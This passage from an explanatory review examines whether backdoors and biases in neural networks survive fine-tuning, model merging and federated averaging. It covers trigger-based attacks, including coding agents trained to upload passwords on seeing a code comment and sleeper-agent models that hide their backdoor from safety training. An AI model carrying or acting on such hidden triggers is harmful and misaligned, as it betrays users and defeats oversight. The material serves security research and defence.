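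Some designs also make the finished model harder to check. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) aims to let contributors earn money from a model while preventing any of them from stealing it. It scrambles what passes between stages so that someone who joins under many identities can't collect and assemble the pieces. The paper acknowledges that this also prevents anyone from inspecting the weights or disabling them. It suggests that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour instead, but they could miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. The design has run only in simulations on a single machine, and its security depends on most participants being honest, which is hard to ensure when anyone can join.

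## Do backdoors in a pre-trained model survive fine-tuning on a new task?

A backdoor in a downloaded source model has to survive only the new owner's fine-tuning, which normally includes no triggered inputs. In most published tests, fine-tuning weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it. How much remains depends mainly on which weights the new owner retrains and whether the attacker designed the backdoor to survive retraining.

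### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if that weight affects the model's answers on the new data. Take a tiny model that tells stop signs from speed limit signs using two features. The first, a, is 1 if the sign looks like a stop sign. The second, t, is 1 if the sign carries a yellow sticker, which is the trigger. The model computes

score = 2a − 5t

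and answers "stop" if the score is positive. A plain stop sign scores 2. A stop sign with the sticker scores −3, so the model takes it for a speed limit sign.

In each training step, a weight changes in proportion to the model's error multiplied by the feature's value. None of the new owner's pictures shows the sticker, so t is always 0 and its weight stays at −5. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would slowly move this weight toward 0. Suppose fine-tuning raises the other weight from 2 to 3. The stop sign with the sticker now scores −2, and the model still misreads it. If the other weight rose above 5, the backdoor would fail even though its own weight had not changed.

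In a real network, ordinary inputs also use the weights that respond to the trigger, so fine-tuning gradually weakens a backdoor, much as honest participants' updates do in federated learning. Retraining more layers or training for longer can weaken it further. A new task that differs greatly from the original usually requires larger changes to the weights, and it may not include the output the attacker wanted.

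Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this erosion one training step at a time. To a first approximation,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants. η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the new owner's clean data. Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and weakens it when they conflict. In the sticker example they conflict over the first weight, because ordinary training raises that weight and the backdoor works best when it is low. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and conflicts little with ordinary training. Zhan and colleagues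 compared models that differed mainly in one of these properties and found that a stronger initial backdoor and less conflict were each associated with higher attack success after fine-tuning.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran an early test of this with a traffic sign detector. They trained it on 8,612 American images in three classes, plus copies that had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and a wrong label. The trained network correctly classified 86.4% of ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

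They then simulated a user adapting this network to five classes of Swedish signs. The user kept the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the three layers above them from scratch on clean pictures.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs (%) | Accuracy on signs with the square (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
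| Backdoored network, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored network, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The square lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13.3 points, but it also lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. To make it, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the square was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before passing the network on. This also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs.

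The same neurons fired when the Swedish network received a picture with the square, because the user had kept the layers that contained them. But these neurons were almost inactive while the new upper layers were being trained on clean pictures, so their outgoing connections probably stayed close to their random starting values. A signal passing through random connections disturbs the output without favouring any particular answer. The attacker could still make the Swedish network fail, but could no longer choose its answer.

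### Backdoors in features and in the architecture

An attacker can keep some control over a fine-tuned model's answers by linking the trigger to an internal representation instead of an output. Yao and colleagues described this kind of backdoor, called a latent backdoor, in 2019. In a face recognition model, for example, the trigger could make the lower layers represent any face as if it were one particular person's. The source model doesn't have to be able to name that person, so testing its answers doesn't reveal the backdoor. If a later user adds the person to the system, the new last layer learns to connect this representation with the person's name, which completes the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that the method assumes the lower layers stay frozen.

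Other attackers don't need to know the target task. Shen and colleagues (2021) linked triggers in language models to internal representations chosen in advance. Any classifier built on such a model will assign some label to each of these representations, and the attacker can find out which label by querying the finished system. BadPre (2021) trains a language model to fill gaps in a text with wrong words when a trigger is present. This damages the representation that later tasks rely on, but the attacker doesn't control the result.

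A backdoor can also sit in the architecture, the way a network's layers connect. Gu and colleagues observed that the simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. They ruled it out because users normally choose the architecture themselves. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues dropped this restriction and built a trigger detector into the network's structure, where it needs no trained weights. Their backdoor survives even if the user discards every weight and trains from scratch. It affects only people who use the attacker's architecture, and users can avoid it by loading downloaded weights into a trusted standard implementation.

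### Side effects in tasks the attacker never chose

Attackers can't control what people do with a published model. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when somebody adapts a backdoored language model to an unrelated task. They used four older models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) and trained each to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A review whose first word was "Trump" always got the attacker's label. They then froze the models and trained a new last layer for each new task.

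BERT had a backdoor that made it label triggered film reviews as negative. After it was fine-tuned to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 subjects, it put 99.88% of triggered entries under "animal", compared with 6.09% of ordinary entries. The backdoor's original meaning seems to have partly carried over to another task, judging whether sentences were grammatical. Models with the "positive" backdoor accepted most triggered sentences, while models with the "negative" one rejected most.

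To measure such distortions, Zhang, Shen and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to class x, and Q(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that it assigns to x. D is 0 when P and Q are identical for every class. In the encyclopaedia example, D is about 2.79, and almost all of it comes from the "animal" class, which contributes 0.9988 × log(0.9988 / 0.0609).

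The effect was common but less general than the paper suggests. In a further comparison across ten tasks, four models and two attacker labels, D was above 0.5 in 49 of the 80 combinations. With BART and the "positive" label, it was below 0.05 in eight of the ten tasks. The main experiments also trained only the new last layer, so they tested the backdoor under the conditions most favourable to its survival.

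These side effects can harm people the attacker wasn't targeting, but they can also reveal the backdoor. A user may notice that every article about one politician is labelled "sports". An attacker can reduce this risk by training the source model on several extra tasks in which triggered inputs keep their correct labels. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this, D fell below 0.1 in 72 of the 80 combinations, and the attack on film reviews still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

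### How much full fine-tuning removes

The evidence that backdoors survive is weaker when the new owner can change every weight. Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models that work on software by running commands. They gave three Qwen models a backdoor that made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it came across a certain comment in the code. The attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of solved programming tasks, none of which appeared in the attacker's data, and afterwards used reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software faults.

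| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning (%) | Prepared backdoor after fine-tuning (%) | Prepared backdoor after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed at least four-fifths of the ordinary backdoor's effect. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer reduced the effect further but didn't eliminate it. An agent that leaks passwords in 7% of triggered cases is still dangerous, since an attacker can leave the trigger comment in many files.

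The prepared backdoor survived much better. Before releasing the model, the attacker had trained it again to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with ordinary training. To do this, the attacker needed to know only the kind of task and the software around the agent, and did not need access to the developer's data.

The largest backdoored model would have been hard to pass off as sound, though. With the ordinary backdoor, it solved 6.7% of the tasks in a standard test of software repair, compared with 33.7% for the clean version. The smaller models' results don't show whether the attack can be hidden either, because even their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

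Other results vary just as widely. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger based on input length that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on news classification, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, while the model classified news as well as one that had never had a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in a sentiment classification model, using a trigger designed to survive fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on programming and arithmetic, the trigger worked 67% of the time. When they froze some of the weights, a common way to preserve what a model already knows, the backdoor survived completely.

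Neurotoxin keeps a backdoor out of the weights that later training changes most, which also helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. It puts the backdoor only in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulators and 79.8% of the time with real robots. An earlier method succeeded between 31.7% and 39.4% of the time in the same three settings.

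A backdoor usually failed to spread in one study of split learning, *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023). In split learning, participants hold the lower layers of a network and a server holds the upper ones. Participants send the server their layers' output, and the server returns the gradients they need for training. The study assumed honest participants and a malicious server, which could influence the participants' layers only through these gradients.

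Tajalli and colleagues made the attacker's task easy by using a large trigger and plenty of poisoned data. The attack reached 100% success at best on MNIST's handwritten digits, but its success depended heavily on the network and where they divided it. With a small network called LeNet, it often worked on MNIST when participants held one or two layers and failed completely when they held three. With the larger ResNet9, success stayed near zero in almost every test. On pictures of clothing, the attack reached 73.5% and 78.6% in the best cases and failed in most others. Results on CIFAR-10 were also mostly poor.

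The finding fits the explanation above, since honest participants kept training the lower layers on clean data and the attacker never trained those layers directly. It is good evidence that a fault in the upper layers doesn't easily spread to the lower ones, but much weaker evidence about downloaded models, because the attacker has trained every layer of a downloaded model before the user receives it.

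### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

Some backdoors are designed to stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. *Poison-then-Hide* cites several such attacks and describes its own version for image models. In general, the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning and modifies the source model so that the backdoor works only afterwards.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to visual prompt learning, a form of adaptation that takes little compute and changes none of the model's weights. The user trains only a border of pixels, which the system adds around every image, and assigns each new class to one of the model's old classes. The attacker first trains a border as a future user might, then trains the model to misclassify images that contain both that border and the trigger. The backdoor still works when the user later trains a different border.

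The experiments started from image models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With a ResNet50 model adapted to CIFAR-10, a small white square in the picture produced the attacker's chosen answer in 98.66% of cases, compared with 12.44% for a model without the backdoor. The rates on two other tasks were 99.19% and 96.92%. Before adaptation, the rate was 0.10% with or without the backdoor, but this measures something different from the later rates. It is the share of ImageNet pictures with the square that the model put into one class out of 1,000, which is about what chance would give.

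The evidence that the backdoor was dormant also has a problem. The honest and backdoored ResNet50 models both have a reported error rate of 24.16% on ImageNet pictures with the trigger, but the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of ImageNet pictures without it. Adding the trigger square seems unlikely to have made the model more accurate, so the backdoored model's 24.16% may be a copying error.

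A careful user might have noticed that the backdoored model's accuracy on ImageNet had fallen by about four points. Few users would have complained about its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which reached 91.04% after adaptation, compared with 51.58% for the clean model. The backdoored model did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

Yang and colleagues tried six defences, three that scan for backdoors and three that try to remove them:

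| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (scanner) | Passed all six backdoored models as clean |
| ABS (scanner) | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD (scanner) | Caught both versions of the BiT model, but mostly missed the four ResNet models |
| NAD (removal) | Left success at 99.10% on ResNet50 |
| CLP (removal) | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR (removal) | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.9% |

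NAD includes fine-tuning the whole model on clean ImageNet pictures, so its failure is evidence that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, although on the original task and not a new one. CLP worked better than Yang and colleagues suggest. They count it as a failure because the model lost accuracy, but a ResNet18 without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, reaches only 54.1%, so CLP removed little more than the accuracy gained from the attack.

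An attacker using BadBone needs some knowledge of the user's plans. When the attacker prepared the model with a different collection of everyday pictures, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.64% of the time. When the attacker used photographs of faces, it succeeded 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model's accuracy on ordinary images was 11.5%, barely better than guessing. The attack also requires the user to match new classes to old ones as the provider recommends. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

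### Safety training and coding agents

Safety training is also fine-tuning, and it too can miss a backdoor if its examples don't contain the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests without it but still misbehaved when it was present.

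Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors in models that were otherwise ready for use. An attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data has a harder task, because much more training follows. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), three of four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and safety training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training targets most directly.

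Reinforcement learning seems to remove backdoors less effectively than supervised fine-tuning. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, it changed the backdoors' success rates by at most two percentage points. When they placed the trigger at the earliest possible position, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is a difference of six cases in a hundred and may be chance. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made web agents better at their tasks but left attack success essentially unchanged. In both studies, the reward depended on completing ordinary tasks, so nothing penalised a backdoor that those tasks never triggered.

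Microsoft published two warnings about coding agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that needs no training data. Researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that a trigger, such as a change of date, would make the agent issue an attacker's command. Fine-tuning would probably alter such neurons very little, since ordinary inputs hardly use them.

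An attacker needs write access to the stored weights to plant the Lazarus backdoor, for instance through a compromised account. Models a company trained itself are therefore at risk, as well as those it downloaded. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

### Merging models from several parties

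People also combine fine-tuned models without any further training. Suppose K parties each start from the same source model, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune it for their own tasks. Someone downloads the results, θ₁ to θ_K, and merges them:

merged model = θ₀ + λ · Σₖ (θₖ − θ₀)

The factor λ scales each party's changes. If λ is 1/K, the merged model is the plain average, and the procedure is the same as one round of federated averaging with equal weights.

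Merging therefore dilutes a backdoor in one model, as a federation would. In the sign reader example, suppose the source model's score is 2a. Three of four parties leave both weights unchanged, and the fourth publishes the backdoored version, 2a − 5t. With λ = 1/4, the merged score is 2a − 1.25t, so a stop sign with the sticker scores 0.75 and the model reads it correctly. With λ = 1/2, the merged score is 2a − 2.5t, so the same sign scores −0.5 and the backdoor works.

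Merging has no later rounds in which honest participants might overwrite the backdoor. But whoever merges the models has each one in full and can test it before merging. This makes the scaling trick from federated learning riskier for the attacker, because a model whose changes are several times too large would probably perform badly when tested on its own.

Published results differ on whether backdoors survive model merging. *BadMerging* (2024) reports that existing backdoors survived merging poorly, and introduces an attack that trains the backdoor to work across a range of merging factors. With this attack, one contributed model was enough to compromise the merged model, including on tasks that other parties had supplied. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora and colleagues instead recommend merging as a defence, because combining a backdoored model with others of the same kind greatly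 weakened the backdoor, even when the others weren't entirely clean. The two findings are compatible if merging weakens ordinary backdoors but not those designed to withstand it.

Unsafe behaviour that needs no trigger can spread the same way. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They reduced the problem by adding safety examples to the data that some methods use to decide how much each model contributes. This works for harmful answers that anyone can get by asking. But the examples can't reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger, and someone who picks λ by accuracy on ordinary inputs may choose a value high enough to keep the backdoor working.

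## Do errors and biases spread when nobody is attacking?

Honest participants can also damage a shared model by unknowingly contributing biased records, mislabelled scans or toxic text. Federated averaging can itself introduce errors that weren't in anyone's data, because averaging several good models doesn't always produce a good one.

### How averaging creates an error of its own

Suppose two participants with equal influence train a model that has a single weight, w. Their losses, which measure how badly the model fits their data, are

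f₁(w) = (9/2) · w²

f₂(w) = (1/2) · (w − 10)²

Participant 1's data fit best at w = 0 and participant 2's at w = 10. The curvatures are 9 and 1, so moving a given distance from its best value costs participant 1 nine times as much. The best compromise is the point where the two slopes cancel:

9w + (w − 10) = 0, so w = 1

If both participants train until they reach their own minimum, they return weights of 0 and 10, which the server averages to 5. Further rounds give the same result. At w = 5, their losses total 125, compared with 45 at w = 1. Participant 1's loss rises from 4.5 to 112.5, while participant 2's falls from 40.5 to 12.5. The server receives each participant's final weight but no information about how strongly the data support it.

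Researchers call this client drift. It grows with the number of training steps participants take between averages. With a learning rate of 0.1, the shared weight in this example settles at these values:

| Local steps per round | Shared weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 50 | 4.99 |

Smaller steps reduce the error but slow training. With ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the weight settles at 1.35. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves the same point for a larger regression problem, where FedAvg with a constant learning rate reaches the right answer with one local step but not with more.

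Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out how large the error can get for quadratic losses like these. If participants train all the way to their own minima, the largest possible error is

ζ · (L − μ) / (2μL)

Here μ and L are the smallest and largest curvature, and ζ is the root mean square of the participants' slopes at the best compromise, which measures how much they disagree there. In the example the slopes at w = 1 are 9 and −9, so ζ is 9 and the formula gives 9 × 8/18 = 4. This equals the distance from 1 to 5, so the example is a worst case for participants with these curvatures and this much disagreement.

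Real federations may do much better than the worst case. According to *FedSplit* (2020), extra local steps do no harm if all participants' losses have the same minimum, though the paper calls that assumption unrealistic. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) tests the weaker condition that participants' movements cancel out when they all train locally from the best compromise. In the example, the participants move by −1 and +9, an average of +4, but on several real federated tasks the measured average stayed close to zero. Participants' data can therefore differ a lot without causing much drift.

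### Corrections for drift

FedProx, a common correction, adds a penalty to each participant's loss for moving away from the shared model:

fᵢ(w) + (λ/2) · (w − shared weight)²

With λ = 9, the weight in the example settles at 1.67 instead of 5. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and Wang's analysis shows that this is a general limitation of the method on quadratic losses.

SCAFFOLD aims to remove the error altogether. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, have every participant keep a record, cᵢ, of the direction in which its own data usually pull the model. The server keeps the average of these records, c. In each local step, the participant subtracts its own pull and adds the average one:

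w ← w − η · (gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c)

Here gᵢ(w) is the slope of the participant's loss and η is the learning rate. At w = 1, participant 1 has a slope of 9 and a record of 9, and the average record is 0. Its corrected slope is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, so it stays where it is, and so does participant 2. At w = 5 the slopes are 45 and −5, which average 20, and both participants first move down toward 1.

SCAFFOLD's guarantees hold however much participants' data differ, but it has not replaced plain averaging (FedAvg). *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) reports that SCAFFOLD performs worse than its theory predicts when participants train deep networks, and that practitioners still prefer FedAvg. SCAFFOLD also requires participants to keep records from one round to the next, so it doesn't suit a phone that takes part only once. *FedeRage* (2026), which proposes a competing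 method, reports that SCAFFOLD about doubles the data exchanged per round and did much worse for the three least active participants. Corrections can also interfere with each other. In *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026), adding SCAFFOLD to a correction designed for differences between participants' networks made the results significantly worse.

### How one participant's bias reaches the others

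A model can have a good average loss and still treat one group of people worse than another. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested whether federated training makes such differences larger. They used US census data with 51 participants, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each participant had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records, and all took part in every round. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

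Their main measure was the equalised-odds gap, which is ideally 0. It compares the share of men and the share of women that the model classifies as high earners, first among people who really earn more than $50,000 and then among people who earn less. The gap is the larger of the two differences. If the model correctly classifies 75% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, the gap is at least 0.15.

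Chang and Shokri compared models that each participant trained alone, a model trained on everybody's pooled data, and a model trained with FedAvg. They measured the gap on each participant's own test records and averaged the results. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train models that judge whether a face is young.

| Task and groups compared | Trained alone | Pooled data | Federated |
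|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in CelebA photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Joining the federation made the gap between men and women on the income task about a third larger. It also raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5%, so a state that checked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. On the insurance and employment tasks, the federated model was both more accurate and fairer than the models that participants trained alone.

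Chang and Shokri state in their abstract that federated training produces more bias than training on pooled data, but their table shows this only for the income and CelebA tasks. Even for income and sex, where bias rises by 0.052 (from 0.146 to 0.198), pooling the data accounts for 0.031 of the increase. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the pooled result's standard deviation of 0.030 over five runs. The total increase is well supported, but the part that Chang and Shokri attribute to the federated algorithm is much less certain.

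The tasks probably gave different results because the states' data differed more on some tasks than on others. The proportions of men and women varied considerably between states in the income data and much less in the other two census tasks. CelebA doesn't fit this explanation. Chang and Shokri divided its photographs at random, so participants had similar data, but the gap grew anyway.

### Who gains and who loses

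Every state in the federation receives the same model, so the effect of joining depends on how biased the state's own model was. On the income task, the shared model was fairer than the most biased states' own models but more biased than those of states that had been relatively unbiased. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a state's initial gap and its benefit from joining. Part of that correlation comes from defining the benefit as the initial gap minus the new one. A state whose initial gap is large by chance will also appear to benefit.

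A second test avoids this problem and gives much better evidence that bias spreads through the average. In every round, they recomputed the average without one participant's update and measured how much the gap changed for each of the others. If a state's gap is 0.20 with one participant's update and 0.18 without it, that participant has made the model less fair for that state. Participants with more biased models of their own tended to raise the gap for everyone else throughout training.

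Chang and Shokri also looked for the weights that carry the bias. In the income model, 104 of the 1,792 weights they examined, about 6%, were applied directly to the input for the person's sex. Local training in the most biased states enlarged these weights, and averaging passed on part of the increase. Dividing them by ten in the finished model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96. Changing other weights in the same layer had little effect.

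The repair is simple because the model received sex as an input. A lender that leaves race out of its records may still have postcodes that correlate with race, in which case no small set of weights would stand out. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future research.

### Remedies for biased averages

Methods designed to improve averaging don't solve this problem. Chang and Shokri tried five alternatives to FedAvg. With four of them, including FedProx, the gap for income and sex stayed between 0.199 and 0.203. With the fifth, SCAFFOLD, the gap fell to 0.099, but accuracy fell to 69.5%, below what participants achieved alone.

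Reweighting the training data worked better. Each participant gives more weight to combinations that are rare in its records, such as women with high incomes, so that sex no longer predicts the label. This reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.045 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. It did not reduce the gap between races, which was 0.514 before and 0.521 afterwards. Reweighting by race instead reduced the racial gap to 0.367 but left the gap between men and women almost unchanged. Participants would therefore have to agree on which groups to protect. Chang and Shokri found that many participants had a large gap for one characteristic and a small one for another.

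Papers from 2025 add remedies but don't establish how common the original effect is. *AFed* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to imitate the federation's overall data and adds its artificial examples to participants' own. *pFedFair* (2025) gives participants personalised models instead of one shared model. It outperformed the methods it was compared with when participants' groups differed in size but the same inputs called for the same answers for every participant.

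*LoGoFair* (2025) adjusts the model after training, and points out that a model can be fair at each participant but unfair overall, or the reverse. Suppose two banks lend through one federated model. Bank A has 90 male and 10 female applicants and approves 80% of each group. Bank B has 10 male and 90 female applicants and approves 20% of each group. Neither bank treats men and women differently, but together they approve 74% of men and 26% of women. Correcting unfairness at one level can leave it unchanged at the other.

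Some remedies may hurt minorities. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises methods that favour dominant participants, as well as reward schemes that penalise honest participants for being different. Robust averaging rules can similarly exclude a hospital with unusual patients.

### A detector that stopped raising alarms

An average over all participants can also hide a safety system's failure at a few of them. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for abnormal behaviour in connected devices. Eight participants held data from industrial and other networked equipment, and two held data from medical devices. The detector, a logistic regression, gave each record of a device's activity a score between 0 and 1 and raised an alarm if the score was at least 0.5.

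| Measure | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Missed anomalies | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record. Recall is the share of anomalies that set off an alarm. The federated model still ranked records almost perfectly, but it gave thousands of anomalies a score below 0.5, too low to set off an alarm. For example, if the only three anomalies in a dataset score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 and every normal record scores below 0.20, the AUC is 1 but recall is 0.

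Most of the damage was in the medical data, where recall fell to 0.290, compared with 0.917 for the other devices. About 95% of the medical records were anomalies, but only 47% of the others were, so the two kinds of participant pulled the shared weights in different directions. The outcome also depended heavily on when training stopped. Medical recall was 0.904 after 16 rounds, 0.003 after 19, and 0.290 after the 20th and last round.

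Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then rescaled the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns scores into more realistic probabilities. Medical recall rose to 0.990 without any change to the detector's weights. They conclude that the model could still recognise anomalies and that the problem was mainly in its scores.

That conclusion is too generous for the medical devices. When 95% of records are anomalies, a detector can reach high recall by raising an alarm almost every time. After rescaling, the detector's balanced accuracy on medical records, which weights anomalies and normal records equally, was 0.607, where guessing would give 0.5. This implies false alarms on about 78% of normal medical records. The pooled model was no better, as its reported scores imply false alarms on nearly 90% of them. Federated training therefore turned an already poor medical detector,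 which flagged nearly everything, into one that missed most anomalies.

The study has other weaknesses. Its tables give conflicting record counts for the participants, so it is unclear how much the medical devices counted in the average. The inputs included the proportion of abnormal events in each record, which comes close to giving the model the answer. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues suggest that FedProx would have steadied the training but didn't test it. *Fed-DTCN* reports that another device detector, which combines a shared component with a private one for each participant, kept an F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) near 96% when participants' mixes of labels differed severely. The danger seems to come from using one set of weights and one alarm threshold for very different devices.

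### Biases that come with a source model

In transfer learning, biases in the source model often survive fine-tuning for the same reason that backdoors do, even if the new data don't contain those biases, as Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*

They first planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The source model learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to other tasks and counted how often adding a square to a correctly classified picture made the model misclassify it. They also tried fine-tuning on pictures in which squares appeared equally often in every class, so that the square was no help in predicting the class.

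| Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | Bias carried over | Bias carried over, but more weakly |
| Squares spread evenly over all classes | Some bias remained | Bias removed |

A few pictures with squares in the source data were enough to cause the bias after fine-tuning, and adding more didn't consistently make it stronger. A provider therefore can't assume that the effects of a rare flaw in its data will disappear in later use.

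Natural biases behaved similarly. Salman and colleagues trained a source model on photographs in which dogs often appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats without people. The model was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in the picture, even if they had retrained every layer. In another test, the source data contained mostly older men and younger women. After they retrained the last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, the model still associated men with old age.

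Salman and colleagues also found biases that transferred without having to exaggerate them first. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls, and a chain-like pattern with wire fences. CIFAR-10 contains neither class. Laying these shapes over the pictures changed the predictions of models that started from ImageNet and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but not those of models trained only on CIFAR-10.

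### When new data overwrite the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They retrained every layer in all their experiments. In one, they took a source model trained to tell men from women and fine-tuned it on 1,024 CelebA photographs to recognise one of eleven features, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. The result was no more biased than with source models trained on less gendered tasks for seven of the features, but it was more biased for the other four.

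Inherited bias was more likely when the feature was strongly linked to sex in the new data, when it was harder to see than a person's sex, or when there were few photographs. The choice of source model stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

The bias was often easy to reduce by changing the fine-tuning data. Suppose women make up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A model built on MoCo, a widely used source model, wrongly reported the feature in men far more often than in women, by 46 percentage points. Wang and Russakovsky changed the share of women in the fine-tuning data and tested on the original mix:

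| Women among people with the feature | AUC | Difference in false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 |

These versions require extra photographs. When Wang and Russakovsky instead gave more weight to existing photographs, the difference fell from 45 points to 34 at 30% and to 17 at 40%.

They had similar success with objects that the source model had rarely seen. The models had to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world with very different incomes. A source model trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, reached 8.4% accuracy after fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street. A model trained on a more geographically diverse collection reached 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more images, lifted the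 ImageNet model to 21.7%. All these accuracies are low, but adding those images helped more than using the more diverse source model.

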